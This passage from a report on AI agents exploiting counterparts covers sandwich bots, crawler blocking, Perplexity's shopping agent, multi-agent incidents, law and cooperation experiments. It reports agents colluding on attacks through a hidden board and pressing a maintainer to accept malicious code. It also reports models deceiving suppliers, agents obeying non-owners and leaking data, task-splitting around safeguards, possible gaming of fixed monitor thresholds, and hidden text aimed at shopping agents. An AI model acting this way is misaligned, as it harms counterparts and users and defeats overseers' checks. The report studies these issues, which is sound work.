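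The bot gained 0.0547 ether, or about $130, before fees. The paper estimates that without the bot, the victim would have received 167.1 million RATO, almost 10 million more. This estimate slightly understates the loss because it uses the average price the bot paid, which the bot's own buying had raised.

The bot misled nobody, so this counts as outplaying. It is also mostly a transfer, since what the victim lost went to the bot, the pool and the block producer. There were on average more than 4,400 such attacks a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

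### Moving trades out of sight

Traders can defend themselves by sending trades privately to the firms that assemble blocks. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, found that the private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from 31.8% in November 2024 to 50.1% in February 2025. Nearly all of the increase came in the final month, so a change in a few popular applications seems a likelier explanation than victims gradually learning to protect themselves.

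Mancino and Rezzoli also followed 36,205 users after their first sandwich attack in the public queue. Within 60 days, 37% had used a private channel. Among users attacked seven times, the figure was 54%. They interpret this as learning, but they have no comparison group of users who were never attacked, and private trading was growing anyway. People who suffer many attacks also trade more, so they have more chances to try a private channel. Users who switched had lost about as much as those who didn't.

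Many victims traded again the same day. Mancino and Rezzoli suggest that most either hadn't noticed the attack or accepted it as a normal expense. Only 6–7.5% stopped using Ethereum for at least 60 days after a first attack, depending on which of the study's figures one uses.

Hiding trades in private channels evidently removed most of the danger of attack, but not all of it. Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed 2,932 attacks on private trades in November and December 2024, which cost the victims $409,237, and 123,030 victims in the public queue. Dividing by their counts of token trades gives about one victim per 30 public trades and one per 2,800 private trades. Bots' own trades inflate the count of private trades, and the detection method misses attacks that span several blocks, but these problems seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

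The exploiters were better hidden than their victims. In those two months, about 99% of the purchases that bots made ahead of a victim were private. The growth of private channels is therefore a poor measure of how much traders use secrecy to defend themselves, since attackers use the same channels.

### How private trades leak

Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, searched six blockchains for attacks on trades that were supposed to be protected, from July 2023 to June 2026. On Ethereum, they traced many victims to auctions run by some private channels. Bots in these auctions bid to trade just after a user, which doesn't harm the user, and the user receives part of the proceeds. The auction has to show bidders some information about the trade, which a dishonest bidder may be able to use to trade ahead of the user as well.

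The MEV-Share auction reveals limited hints about each trade and a scrambled version of its identifier. The MEVBlocker auction reveals more about the trades but mixes real ones with decoys. A bot that watches both can pick out the real trades by scrambling MEVBlocker's identifiers in the same way and looking for matches. Of the victims that Heimbach and colleagues could link to any auction, 28% appeared in both MEV-Share and MEVBlocker. A third auction, Blink, gives full details only to approved bidders, and 62% of the linked victims appeared there. These overlaps make the auctions a plausible source of the leaks, but they don't prove it.

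The table shows the attacks found on protected trades. It includes only bots with at least 100 attacks, so a zero means no persistent attacker was found.

| Blockchain | Protection | Attacks | Bots | Bots' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Trades go only to upcoming block producers | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345 million |
| Tron | Public queue, first come, first served | 38,567 | 12 | $643,000 |
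| Ethereum | Private channels | 30,607 | 7 | $255,000 |
| Base | One operator receives and orders trades | 1,889 | 4 | $2,400 |
| Arbitrum | One operator receives and orders trades | 0 | 0 | – |
| Monad | Trades go only to upcoming block producers | 0 | 0 | – |

Solana and Monad have similar protections but opposite results, so design alone doesn't determine how much exploitation occurs. But Monad had been running for only seven months, and Solana's first recorded attack came years after its launch.

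Base and Arbitrum are rollups, networks that process trades separately and then record them on Ethereum. In *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also found that sandwich attacks were rare on rollups with private queues. Most of the suspicious patterns they examined were false positives, and the median return was negative.

All seven Ethereum bots in the table probably belong to a single owner, because one usually took over from another within a week and their code is similar. They paid 59% of their gross profit in fees. Trades they could only partly see were harder to attack, and their purchases typically landed 58 transactions ahead of the victim's instead of immediately before it.

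But secrecy can make the remaining exploitation more profitable. Ethereum occasionally discards a block after publishing it, which exposes the private trades inside before they enter a later block. Some of these trades also reappear in the public queue, where any bot can find them. Bots attacking those trades paid 76% of their gross profit in fees, and the median attack earned one cent. When a trade was visible only in the discarded block, fees took 11% and the median profit was $37. Fewer bots were looking for these trades, so the attackers didn't have to bid away their profits to block producers.

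### Traps for the bots

Some people responded by exploiting the exploitative bots. In June 2026, an attacker created fake tokens and offered a well-known sandwich bot, JaredFromSubway, small but real profits for trading them. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* describes how, over 97 blocks, the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its real tokens. The bot never withdrew the permissions, and the attacker used them to take about $7.5 million. *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026) gives the same figure, although many reports gave $15 million.

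The bot fell for the same kind of bait that makes departing from safe play risky in rock-paper-scissors. Its operator wrote to the attacker, "Well played", then asked for about half the money back and threatened legal action. The operator had made millions from 6.4 million transactions, so sandwiching may still have been profitable overall, even after a loss this large.

The most elaborate trap came in April 2023, when two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from three sandwich bots in 12 seconds. They used a weakness in the system that passes assembled blocks to validators, the participants who propose blocks to the network. An intermediary called a relay normally makes a validator commit to a block before seeing what is in it. CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024) reports that the brothers set up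 16 validators in preparation. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) and BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* describe the steps.

1. When one of their validators was due to propose a block, the brothers placed eight bait trades in the public queue, and the bots submitted purchases to go ahead of them.
2. The validator signed a commitment with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and revealed the block.
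3. The Ethereum network rejected the invalid block, which left the brothers free to propose another.
4. In the new block they kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens. The bots pushed up the price, the brothers sold to them, and the bots were left with nearly worthless tokens.

The network fined the validator about 1 ether. In May 2024, US prosecutors brought charges against the brothers that included wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. According to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*, the defence argued that the brothers had outsmarted predatory bots in a system governed by economic incentives. The jury could not agree, and the case ended in a mistrial in November 2025.

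Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, ending the first US criminal case about this kind of trading on Ethereum. Fraud requires a material misrepresentation, and she found none. The brothers did not promise the bots that a trade would go through by putting it in the public queue, and people who put trades there do not agree to be sandwiched. The false commitment did not influence the relay, because the relay never checked the relevant fields. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her calling Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She did not rule on whether the brothers had behaved well.

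Each of these traps took far more than the seven private-trade bots earned in three years. The threat of a trap gives a bot's owner a reason to be careful, but it helps ordinary traders only if it makes sandwiching unprofitable. In both traps, the money went to the trapper, not the people the bots had exploited.

### Whether Ethereum was destabilized

Trading did not collapse. Ethereum still processed more than 35 million transactions in February 2025, and most victims kept using it. Trading became more opaque, though, and has stayed that way. Some communication also became less truthful, since decoy trades are false messages even when they protect honest users. But there is no sign that these changes stopped most trades that benefit both sides.

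Traders who use private channels have to trust auction operators and the firms that assemble blocks, and users of most rollups have to trust a single operator. Traders who stay in the public queue still face nearly all the attacks. Counting only sandwich attacks would miss the growing dependence on intermediaries, which has replaced part of the harm. This dependence fits Akerlof's warning that remedies for dishonesty concentrate power.

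On Solana, outside intervention may have reduced attacks. They peaked at about 125,000 a day, just before the company Jito closed a temporary public queue. They then averaged about 41,000 a day until January 2025 and about 26,000 through the rest of that year. The average fell to about 21,000 after October 2025, when the last of several rounds of validators were expelled over such attacks. Heimbach and colleagues show that attackers changed their methods over the same period, so the expulsions can't account for the whole fall.

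These records are the best long-run evidence that exploitation leads to secrecy but doesn't necessarily end cooperation. They are weaker evidence about AI agents, because a sandwich bot mostly looks for one pattern and can't make a promise, explain itself or agree to stop. AI agents that can do these things might reach a truce more easily, or deceive each other in more ways.

### Crawlers and websites

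A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should leave alone, and crawlers obey it voluntarily. Search engines had good reason to comply, because they sent readers to the sites they copied. Crawlers that collect text for AI models send few readers back, so a site pays to serve them and may get nothing in return. This fits the definition of exploitation only when a crawler takes advantage of a site's reliance on good faith.

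Websites responded quickly by restricting crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) studied 14,000 web domains used in AI training data. In a single year, robots.txt restrictions closed off about 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used collection, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Some sites were probably protecting copyright or hoping to sell licences rather than reacting to badly behaved crawlers.

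Because robots.txt is only a request, developers have built other defences. In March 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, introduced AI Labyrinth, which leads unwelcome crawlers into a maze of machine-generated pages to waste their time. Anubis, a free program released in January 2025, makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it can load a page.

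A computational puzzle that browsers must solve before loading a page hardly delays one reader, but it may not cost the operator of a determined crawler much. At one second of processor time per page, a million pages require about 278 hours, or about $14 at an assumed price of 5 cents an hour. Puzzles probably work best against crawlers too simple to run them. They can also shut out archives, researchers and people with unusual browsers, which is a form of defensive hostility.

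Blocking crawlers gives their operators a reason to disguise them. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of doing this. Cloudflare had created new websites that barred all crawlers, and found that Perplexity could still answer questions about their contents. It reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from software posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this, saying that Cloudflare had misattributed another company's traffic and confused assistants acting for users with crawlers. TollBit, which sells paid access to websites, reported that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to about 13% in mid-2025. Cloudflare sells defences against crawlers, so both it and TollBit benefit from such findings.

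Charging crawlers for access could restore some cooperation. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page, and that September a group of publishers and technology companies launched the Really Simple Licensing standard. A crawler has to identify itself to pay, so a site can admit it and still block the rest. But a company will pay only if the price is lower than the expected cost of evading the block, including any legal risk, so sites have to charge less when crawlers can disguise themselves cheaply.

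### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly accessing customer accounts and ignoring requests to stop. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon claims that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, then broke that agreement and disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

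The two companies disagree about who is exploiting whom. Amazon presents the agent as a security risk. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to block customers from using Comet because agents ignore Amazon's "pervasive advertising". A shop that earns money by steering customers towards advertised products would lose some of that income if they used an assistant that ignores advertisements, even if the customers benefited. The agent may be hiding to avoid being refused, and the shop refusing it may be profiting from human weaknesses.

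A federal judge barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon in March 2026, finding strong evidence that it broke an anti-hacking law. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order on 4 August. It held that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, were "accessing" Amazon, so the hacking claim was unlikely to succeed (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents acting for users can lawfully access online platforms. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

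Rijo (2026) concludes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agents like Perplexity's. This goes further than the ruling, which concerned a temporary order and left the rest of the lawsuit to the lower court. Amazon can still try to block the agent by technical means. If courts won't make agents identify themselves, shops have more reason to invest in detecting them, and developers have more reason to invest in disguising them.

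### Assistants that meet other assistants

Assistants also interact with each other. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. The paper's own study used six agents on private servers. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run programs. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

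Many of the researchers' attacks succeeded. Agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners and disclosed sensitive information. Some accepted false identities. Agents also spread unsafe practices and defamatory claims to each other. Other attacks failed, including attempts to get agents to forge emails, and in one case agents coordinated with each other over suspicious requests.

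People set out to cause these failures, so the study shows what an attacker could do but not how often agents exploit each other in normal use. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely pursued goals on their own, even when told to. An attacker could use one compromised assistant to reach others, but the study contains little evidence that an assistant would do this unprompted.

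Most incidents outside such studies have been of other kinds. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, examines three prominent incidents.

- OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to share methods for attacking the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. One agent justified continuing on the ground that its peers were doing it.
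- Copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. They also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.
- A hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents, which got around the safeguards.

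The first two cases are mainly collusion, and the third is misuse by people. The victims were companies and a human maintainer, and no assistant in these cases profited from the weakness of another user's assistant. The agents in the first case may have been too willing to trust each other, so a rule against exploiting counterparts would not have stopped them. Agents trained to be more suspicious might have resisted, but suspicion also carries risks.

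Anderson cites evidence of one such danger from the simulated vending businesses described in the previous section. Anthropic attributed the Claude models' misconduct there to training in running businesses and training in resisting adversarial agents. The misconduct disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Because both were removed together, it is unclear how much each contributed. But if the training in resisting adversarial agents was partly responsible, a developer that trains an agent to withstand exploitation may also teach it to exploit others.

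## Rules that restrict exploiting a counterpart, and tests of them

Besides making agents harder to exploit, developers and governments can restrict what agents do to each other. They first have to decide which kinds of exploitation to restrict, because ordinary competition also involves profiting from other people's mistakes.

### Bluffing and fair competition

In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), the business writer Albert Carr compared business to poker, where players expect each other to bluff and nobody considers a bluffer dishonest. He argued that a company may mislead others in ways that are customary in business, as long as it obeys the law. But he also recognized limits beyond the formal rules, noting that ethical poker players disapprove of anyone who gets opponents drunk or secretly teams up with another player.

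The philosopher Joseph Heath is stricter. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) and later work, he asks why a company may ruin a competitor by selling a better product, when deliberately ruining someone would normally be wrong. He answers that competition gives everyone else lower prices and better products. Competition therefore justifies only conduct that helps markets work efficiently. A company that profits from pollution or from its customers' ignorance can't use competition as an excuse, even if it breaks no law.

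Carr and Heath had human managers in mind, but their tests also apply to agents. Both would let an agent exploit a competitor's habit of bidding too late. They would probably disagree about the hotel that hides a $20 charge from its guests. Carr would accept the charge if it is legal and customary, while Heath would object that the hotel is profiting from guests' ignorance instead of offering a better room.

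Carr and Heath also disagree about deception. If an agent invents a competing quote to get a discount, that is an ordinary bluff by Carr's standard, but by Heath's it puts false information into a market that depends on accurate prices.

Extortion is harder to classify. Carr would treat a lawful threat to walk away as hard bargaining. Heath's test depends on whether the victim has other options. Threats to leave are part of how markets set prices when there are many sellers, but a sole seller's power to dictate terms is a market failure.

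Carr's argument is weakest where the players haven't knowingly joined the game. An owner who asks an agent to sell a bicycle may not know that the buyer's agent is likely to bluff. Heath's test doesn't depend on the victim's consent, but someone has to judge whether a practice makes a market more efficient, and economists often disagree about that. An agent could hardly settle that in the middle of a deal, so a usable rule has to name more specific conduct.

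### Misleading orders and mistaken prices

The US ban on spoofing is a good example of a specific rule. In 2010, Congress made it illegal to place a bid or offer on a futures exchange while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts. Traders may still cancel orders when they change their minds, and they may trade as fast as they like.

In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under this ban. His program worked for both buying and selling, but a purchase went roughly like this.

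1. It placed a small order to buy slightly below the market price.
2. It placed much larger orders to sell, which made it look as if many contracts were about to come onto the market.
3. Other traders lowered their prices, and one of them filled the small order.
4. The program cancelled the large orders, usually within a fraction of a second, and then did the reverse to sell at a higher price.

Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks. Other traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. His programmer testified that the large orders were meant as decoys. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017.

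The ban applies only to traders who send a false signal, so a firm that outplays its rivals merely by reacting to news faster stays within the law. It doesn't matter whether a person or a program reads the signal, because the offence depends on the sender's intent. In the Ethereum case described earlier, by contrast, prosecutors relied on a general fraud law and had to prove a misrepresentation, which the judge did not find.

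Contract law deals with a different situation, in which one side profits from the other's error without causing it. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided such a case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. A fault at Quoine left the exchange with almost no orders. B2C2's program was written to offer ether in such conditions at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price. Quoine's system, which was automatically closing some customers' positions at the time, accepted the offer. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

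Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, a court can cancel a contract if one side was mistaken about a term and the other knew it. The judges asked what B2C2's programmer knew, since the program only followed fixed rules. He had not written the price into the program in order to profit from a mistake he foresaw, so the majority held that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades. One judge, Lord Mance, thought the trades should not stand, because any trader who had seen these prices would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

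A language-model agent could recognize a counterpart's mistake during a negotiation without its programmer knowing about it. If courts consider only what the programmer knew, the owner could keep the profit even though the agent deliberately exploited the mistake. The trial judge in *Quoine* left open how the law should treat programs that could be said to have minds of their own.

### Rules for persons and the software that represents them

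The European Union's AI Act (2024) has banned two kinds of exploitation since February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The first also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

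These bans protect people, so it is unclear how far they cover people's agents. Suppose a restaurant's web page contains hidden text telling shopping agents to choose it. The customer never sees the text, which distorts only the agent's decision. A lawyer could argue that the restaurant manipulated the customer through the agent, but a disappointing $20 meal is unlikely to count as significant harm. An agent that gives up too quickly in a negotiation is not vulnerable because of age, disability or economic hardship, although its owner may be.

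EU consumer law sets a lower threshold. It bans misleading commercial practices that are likely to change what the average consumer buys, whether or not they cause significant harm. But the average consumer is a person too, so courts would have to decide whether the ban covers claims that mislead only software.

People still bear the losses. Affonso (2026) describes "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, so that customers can lose out even though nobody has agreed to anything. Legislators could close the gap by regulating the deployer's conduct, as Congress did with spoofing, regardless of whether the counterpart is a person or an agent.

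### What developers tell their models

Developers can set limits without waiting for legislation. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, covers negotiation between agents. It distinguishes Claude's principals from everyone else in a conversation. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation scenario", but it doesn't represent that party's interests. It should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, and may treat them with suspicion if they become adversarial. Claude should generally apply the same values to people and AI systems in the same role.

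This leaves agents plenty of room to outplay a counterpart. The agents in Anthropic's office market that got better prices by bargaining well were doing what the company asks for, unlike the Claude models that invented competing quotes in simulated vending businesses.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the principal more control. It ranks instructions by authority, in what OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command. In the October 2025 version, a model should not mislead users, developers or third parties by default, and only explicit instructions can override this. An instruction to maximize profit would therefore not permit a model to lie to a supplier, but an instruction to tell the supplier about a fictitious rival might. OpenAI adds that customers who use a model to mislead others may violate its usage policies, which it enforces separately.

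In one of the document's examples, a developer tells a model not to reveal that it is based on GPT-4, and if a user asks, the approved response is to say it isn't sure. A counterpart could get the same answer, so it can't rely on such an agent to identify itself.

OpenAI also forbids its models to enforce laws or morality on their own initiative. This is a sensible precaution against vigilantism, but it limits how much agents can discipline each other. Under this rule, an agent can probably refuse to deal with a known cheat, since that protects its principal, but it cannot spend the principal's money to punish a cheat for the good of the market unless the principal asks it to.

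Written guidance works only as well as the training that puts it into effect, and both companies warn that their models don't always behave as described. In the latest simulated vending tests, models from both companies deceived suppliers when told to make money. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the specification. Tests in which a model can profit by misleading another agent would be the most informative about exploitation.

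### Identity, payments and market design

Rules are easier to enforce if an agent can be linked to someone responsible for it. Several technical standards introduced in 2025 provide part of this link.

| Standard | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (Google) | A public "agent card" with the agent's provider, skills, address and login method | Whether the agent's claims about itself are true |
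| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | Signed records showing what a user authorized an agent to buy | Whether the price was good |
| ERC-8004 (Ethereum developers) | Public registries of agents' identities, customer ratings and independent checks | Whether the ratings are genuine |

With the payments protocol, for example, a user can sign an instruction to buy concert tickets for up to $200. A bank can later confirm that the user authorized the agent's purchase. The record would be just as valid if a cleverer seller had persuaded the agent to pay $200 for tickets that others got for $120. ERC-8004's designers acknowledge that an operator can create many fake agents to praise its real one.

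*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to deliberately design the economy in which agents trade. They call this a "sandbox economy" and ask how permeable its boundary with the human economy should be. A less permeable boundary would reduce the damage that a crash among agents does to the human economy, but it would also make the agents' trades less useful. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default.

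One of their proposals addresses unequal bargaining power by giving each user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for scarce resources in auctions, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. This would prevent rich users from outbidding everyone else. It would do less about differences in skill. In Anthropic's market, everyone started with $100, and the users with the stronger model still got better prices. A well-designed auction could reduce that advantage by making it best to bid what an item is worth, which leaves a skilled negotiator little to exploit.

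Tomašev and colleagues also suggest tamper-resistant credentials that would let agents prove facts about themselves and carry a reputation between platforms. They propose layered oversight, in which automated systems monitor for problems and refer difficult cases to people. Most of these are design proposals without experimental results.

### Mechanisms that make restraint pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. It tested them in four games with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and each model was told to maximize its own points. One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

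In the repeated game, the same players meet again after each round with a probability of 80%, so they play five rounds on average. If both always cooperate, each earns 2 points a round, or 10 in total on average. A player that always defects against a partner that never forgives earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 7 in total on average.

With reputation, players change partners every round but can see what their new partner did in recent rounds. One version also showed how that partner's previous partners had behaved, so an agent could tell an unprovoked defection from a justified one.

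With mediation, players can hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. Under a good plan, the third party cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of the one who delegates if only one does. An agent that delegates earns 2 points against another that delegates and at least 1 against anyone else, so it never does worse than by defecting. It still exploits a naive counterpart that cooperates without delegating, earning 3 points while the counterpart gets 0.

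With contracts, the players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The table shows average payoffs over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues used a version of the replicator equation to make better-scoring models more common over 1,000 steps.

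| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the agents that failed to cooperate. In the dinner game described earlier, customers who copied the highest-scoring model would have destroyed much of the group's joint gain. These results suggest that copying the highest-scoring model can instead increase joint gains where market rules make exploitation unprofitable.

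In their written reasoning, the agents mostly cited their own payoffs and equilibrium play rather than fairness. A market with good mechanisms might therefore not need agents with good values. But Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The mechanisms thus make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

Reputation worked worst, which is discouraging for the new standards that record ratings. Agents rarely cooperated with partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with those that had no record. Extra information about earlier partners seemed to make the results slightly worse, although the difference is within the margin of error. Agents may need training in how to use a reputation system before it can protect them.

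Contracts produced the highest joint gains in the mixed population, but the models shared them unequally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. Even when a mechanism prevents defection, a generous agent can evidently end up with much less than its share.

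The experiments assumed that contracts enforce themselves and that mediators keep their promises. Each combination of models was repeated only three times, and nobody trained an agent specifically to get around the mechanisms. The KataGo experiments suggest a determined attacker might find weaknesses that these general-purpose models missed.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which a player could give resources to a partner, who received twice the amount given. Agents could see some of their partner's past behaviour. The better-performing half of each generation survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before developing their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not.

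Vallinder and Hughes then let agents spend some of their resources to take away twice as much from another agent. This raised the Claude agents' earnings further but didn't help the other two models. All three models are now obsolete, so their ranking no longer matters, but the result is still a warning that a punishment rule can fail if agents use it badly.

### Written bans and enforced penalties

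Adding a prohibition to an agent's instructions is easier than building any of these mechanisms. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prohibition alone is enough. The rule it tested was against collusion, so the experiment shows how agents respond to a ban that reduces their profits, not what a ban on exploiting counterparts would achieve.

In each run, two agents representing firms decided how much of each of two products to make, and higher output lowered the price. They could collude by each leaving one product to the other. In the earlier study this experiment builds on, a firm might make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, while its rival had the opposite costs. With that study's demand figures, each firm earns about 1,444 a round if they compete in both products. If they divide the market, each earns up to 1,800, and their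 customers' combined gain falls from about 2,689 to 1,800.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rule. In the second, the agents' instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions according to a published schedule. The agents saw their current status every round, along with advice on how to clear it.

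| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0–4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Penalties lowered the score by 1.2 points compared with the written ban, a large effect of about 1.2 standard deviations. They lowered it for all six combinations of models. The written ban made little difference on average, but it lowered Grok-4 Fast's score from 3.20 to 2.40 and raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

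The fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100% for repeated violations. A firm that earned 1,800 by dividing the market would keep only 1,170 after the smallest fine, less than it would earn by competing. Still, the threat alone was rarely enough to deter firms. In 81 of the 90 runs, the system issued at least one warning or penalty, and it imposed 427 fines in all.

The size of the effect may be misleading, because the monitor and the final score used the same measures of market division. An agent could lower its score by learning what the monitor measured, even if it found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. Lower profits suggest that competition increased, but fines account for some of the fall, and the published comparison doesn't include customers' gains. The agents under penalties also received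 feedback every round, so part of the improvement may come from being told what they were doing wrong.

The written ban was also a weaker kind of rule than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which the companies use to train their models as well as to instruct them. Its failure shows that a paragraph in the instructions is unreliable when it conflicts with a profit goal, but leaves open whether training can make agents more honest.

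### When only some agents hold back

If only one agent holds back from exploiting others, it may lose to those that don't. In Tewolde and colleagues' games without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and it scored −0.13. It would have scored higher if every agent, itself included, had defected.

But GPT-4o's mistake was to cooperate with agents that took advantage of it. An agent can be completely honest and still refuse bad offers, demand payment in advance or leave. Anthropic's guidance allows for this by permitting suspicion of adversarial agents. Reciprocators do well in the evolutionary models because they, too, stop cooperating with agents that exploit them.

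Honesty can still be a disadvantage where nobody checks claims, and even the honesty-guided bidders in *Evolving Deception* often lied. A rule that binds every bidder can remove this disadvantage, as the spoofing ban does for futures traders.

Honest agents may also profit from restraint if they can prove it. In the invented market described earlier, a buyer facing 20% exploiters does best by checking every seller, and gains 4 points a meeting. A buyer that could go straight to a certified honest seller would gain 10, so it would be willing to give up to 6 points in a higher price or a certification fee. The certificate's value depends on exploiters being unable to get one, so they would still have to be detected.

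### Detecting violations without punishing the innocent

Rules are hard to enforce when violations are hard to see. Inspectors who catch only some exploiters can compensate with larger fines, but larger fines also do more damage when inspectors fine honest agents by mistake.

The invented market shows how accurate the inspectors need to be. An exploiter gains 30 from a victim, and an honest seller gains 10 from a deal. Suppose inspectors impose a fine *F* on exploiters with probability *p* and wrongly on honest sellers with probability *q*. Honest sellers earn more on average than exploiters if 10 − *qF* is greater than 30 − *pF*, so *F* must be above 20/(*p* − *q*). For honest sellers to make a profit on average, *F* must also be below 10/*q*. Both conditions can hold only if *p* is more than three times *q*.

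Catching one exploiter in ten could therefore be enough. If inspectors wrongly fine 2% of honest sellers, any fine between 250 and 500 works. If they wrongly fine 5%, no fine works, because one large enough to deter exploiters would also drive out honest sellers.

It is much easier to prove that an agent lied than that it chose an offer because it predicted a particular weakness. A false statement about price or delivery leaves a written record, which an auditor can compare with what the agent knew at the time. Agents' private reasoning can also provide evidence, as long as agents don't learn to leave their plans out of it. Because of this difference, a ban on outplaying would produce many more wrongful penalties than a ban on lying.

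An agent's owner has little reason to report the agent's violations, so someone else has to look for them. Platforms are well placed to do this because they see both sides of many deals, but a platform that earns commission on every sale may not want to drive away its most profitable sellers. Auditors would need access to confidential information, such as the lowest price a seller would accept.

### Vague rules and cartels

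The word "exploitation" alone is too vague for a rule. An agent can't tell from either its moral or its game-theoretic definition whether it may accept a surprisingly low price. The spoofing ban avoids this problem by prohibiting one specific kind of conduct. Regulators could similarly ban false claims about competing offers, hidden instructions aimed at other agents, or threats to damage a counterpart's systems.

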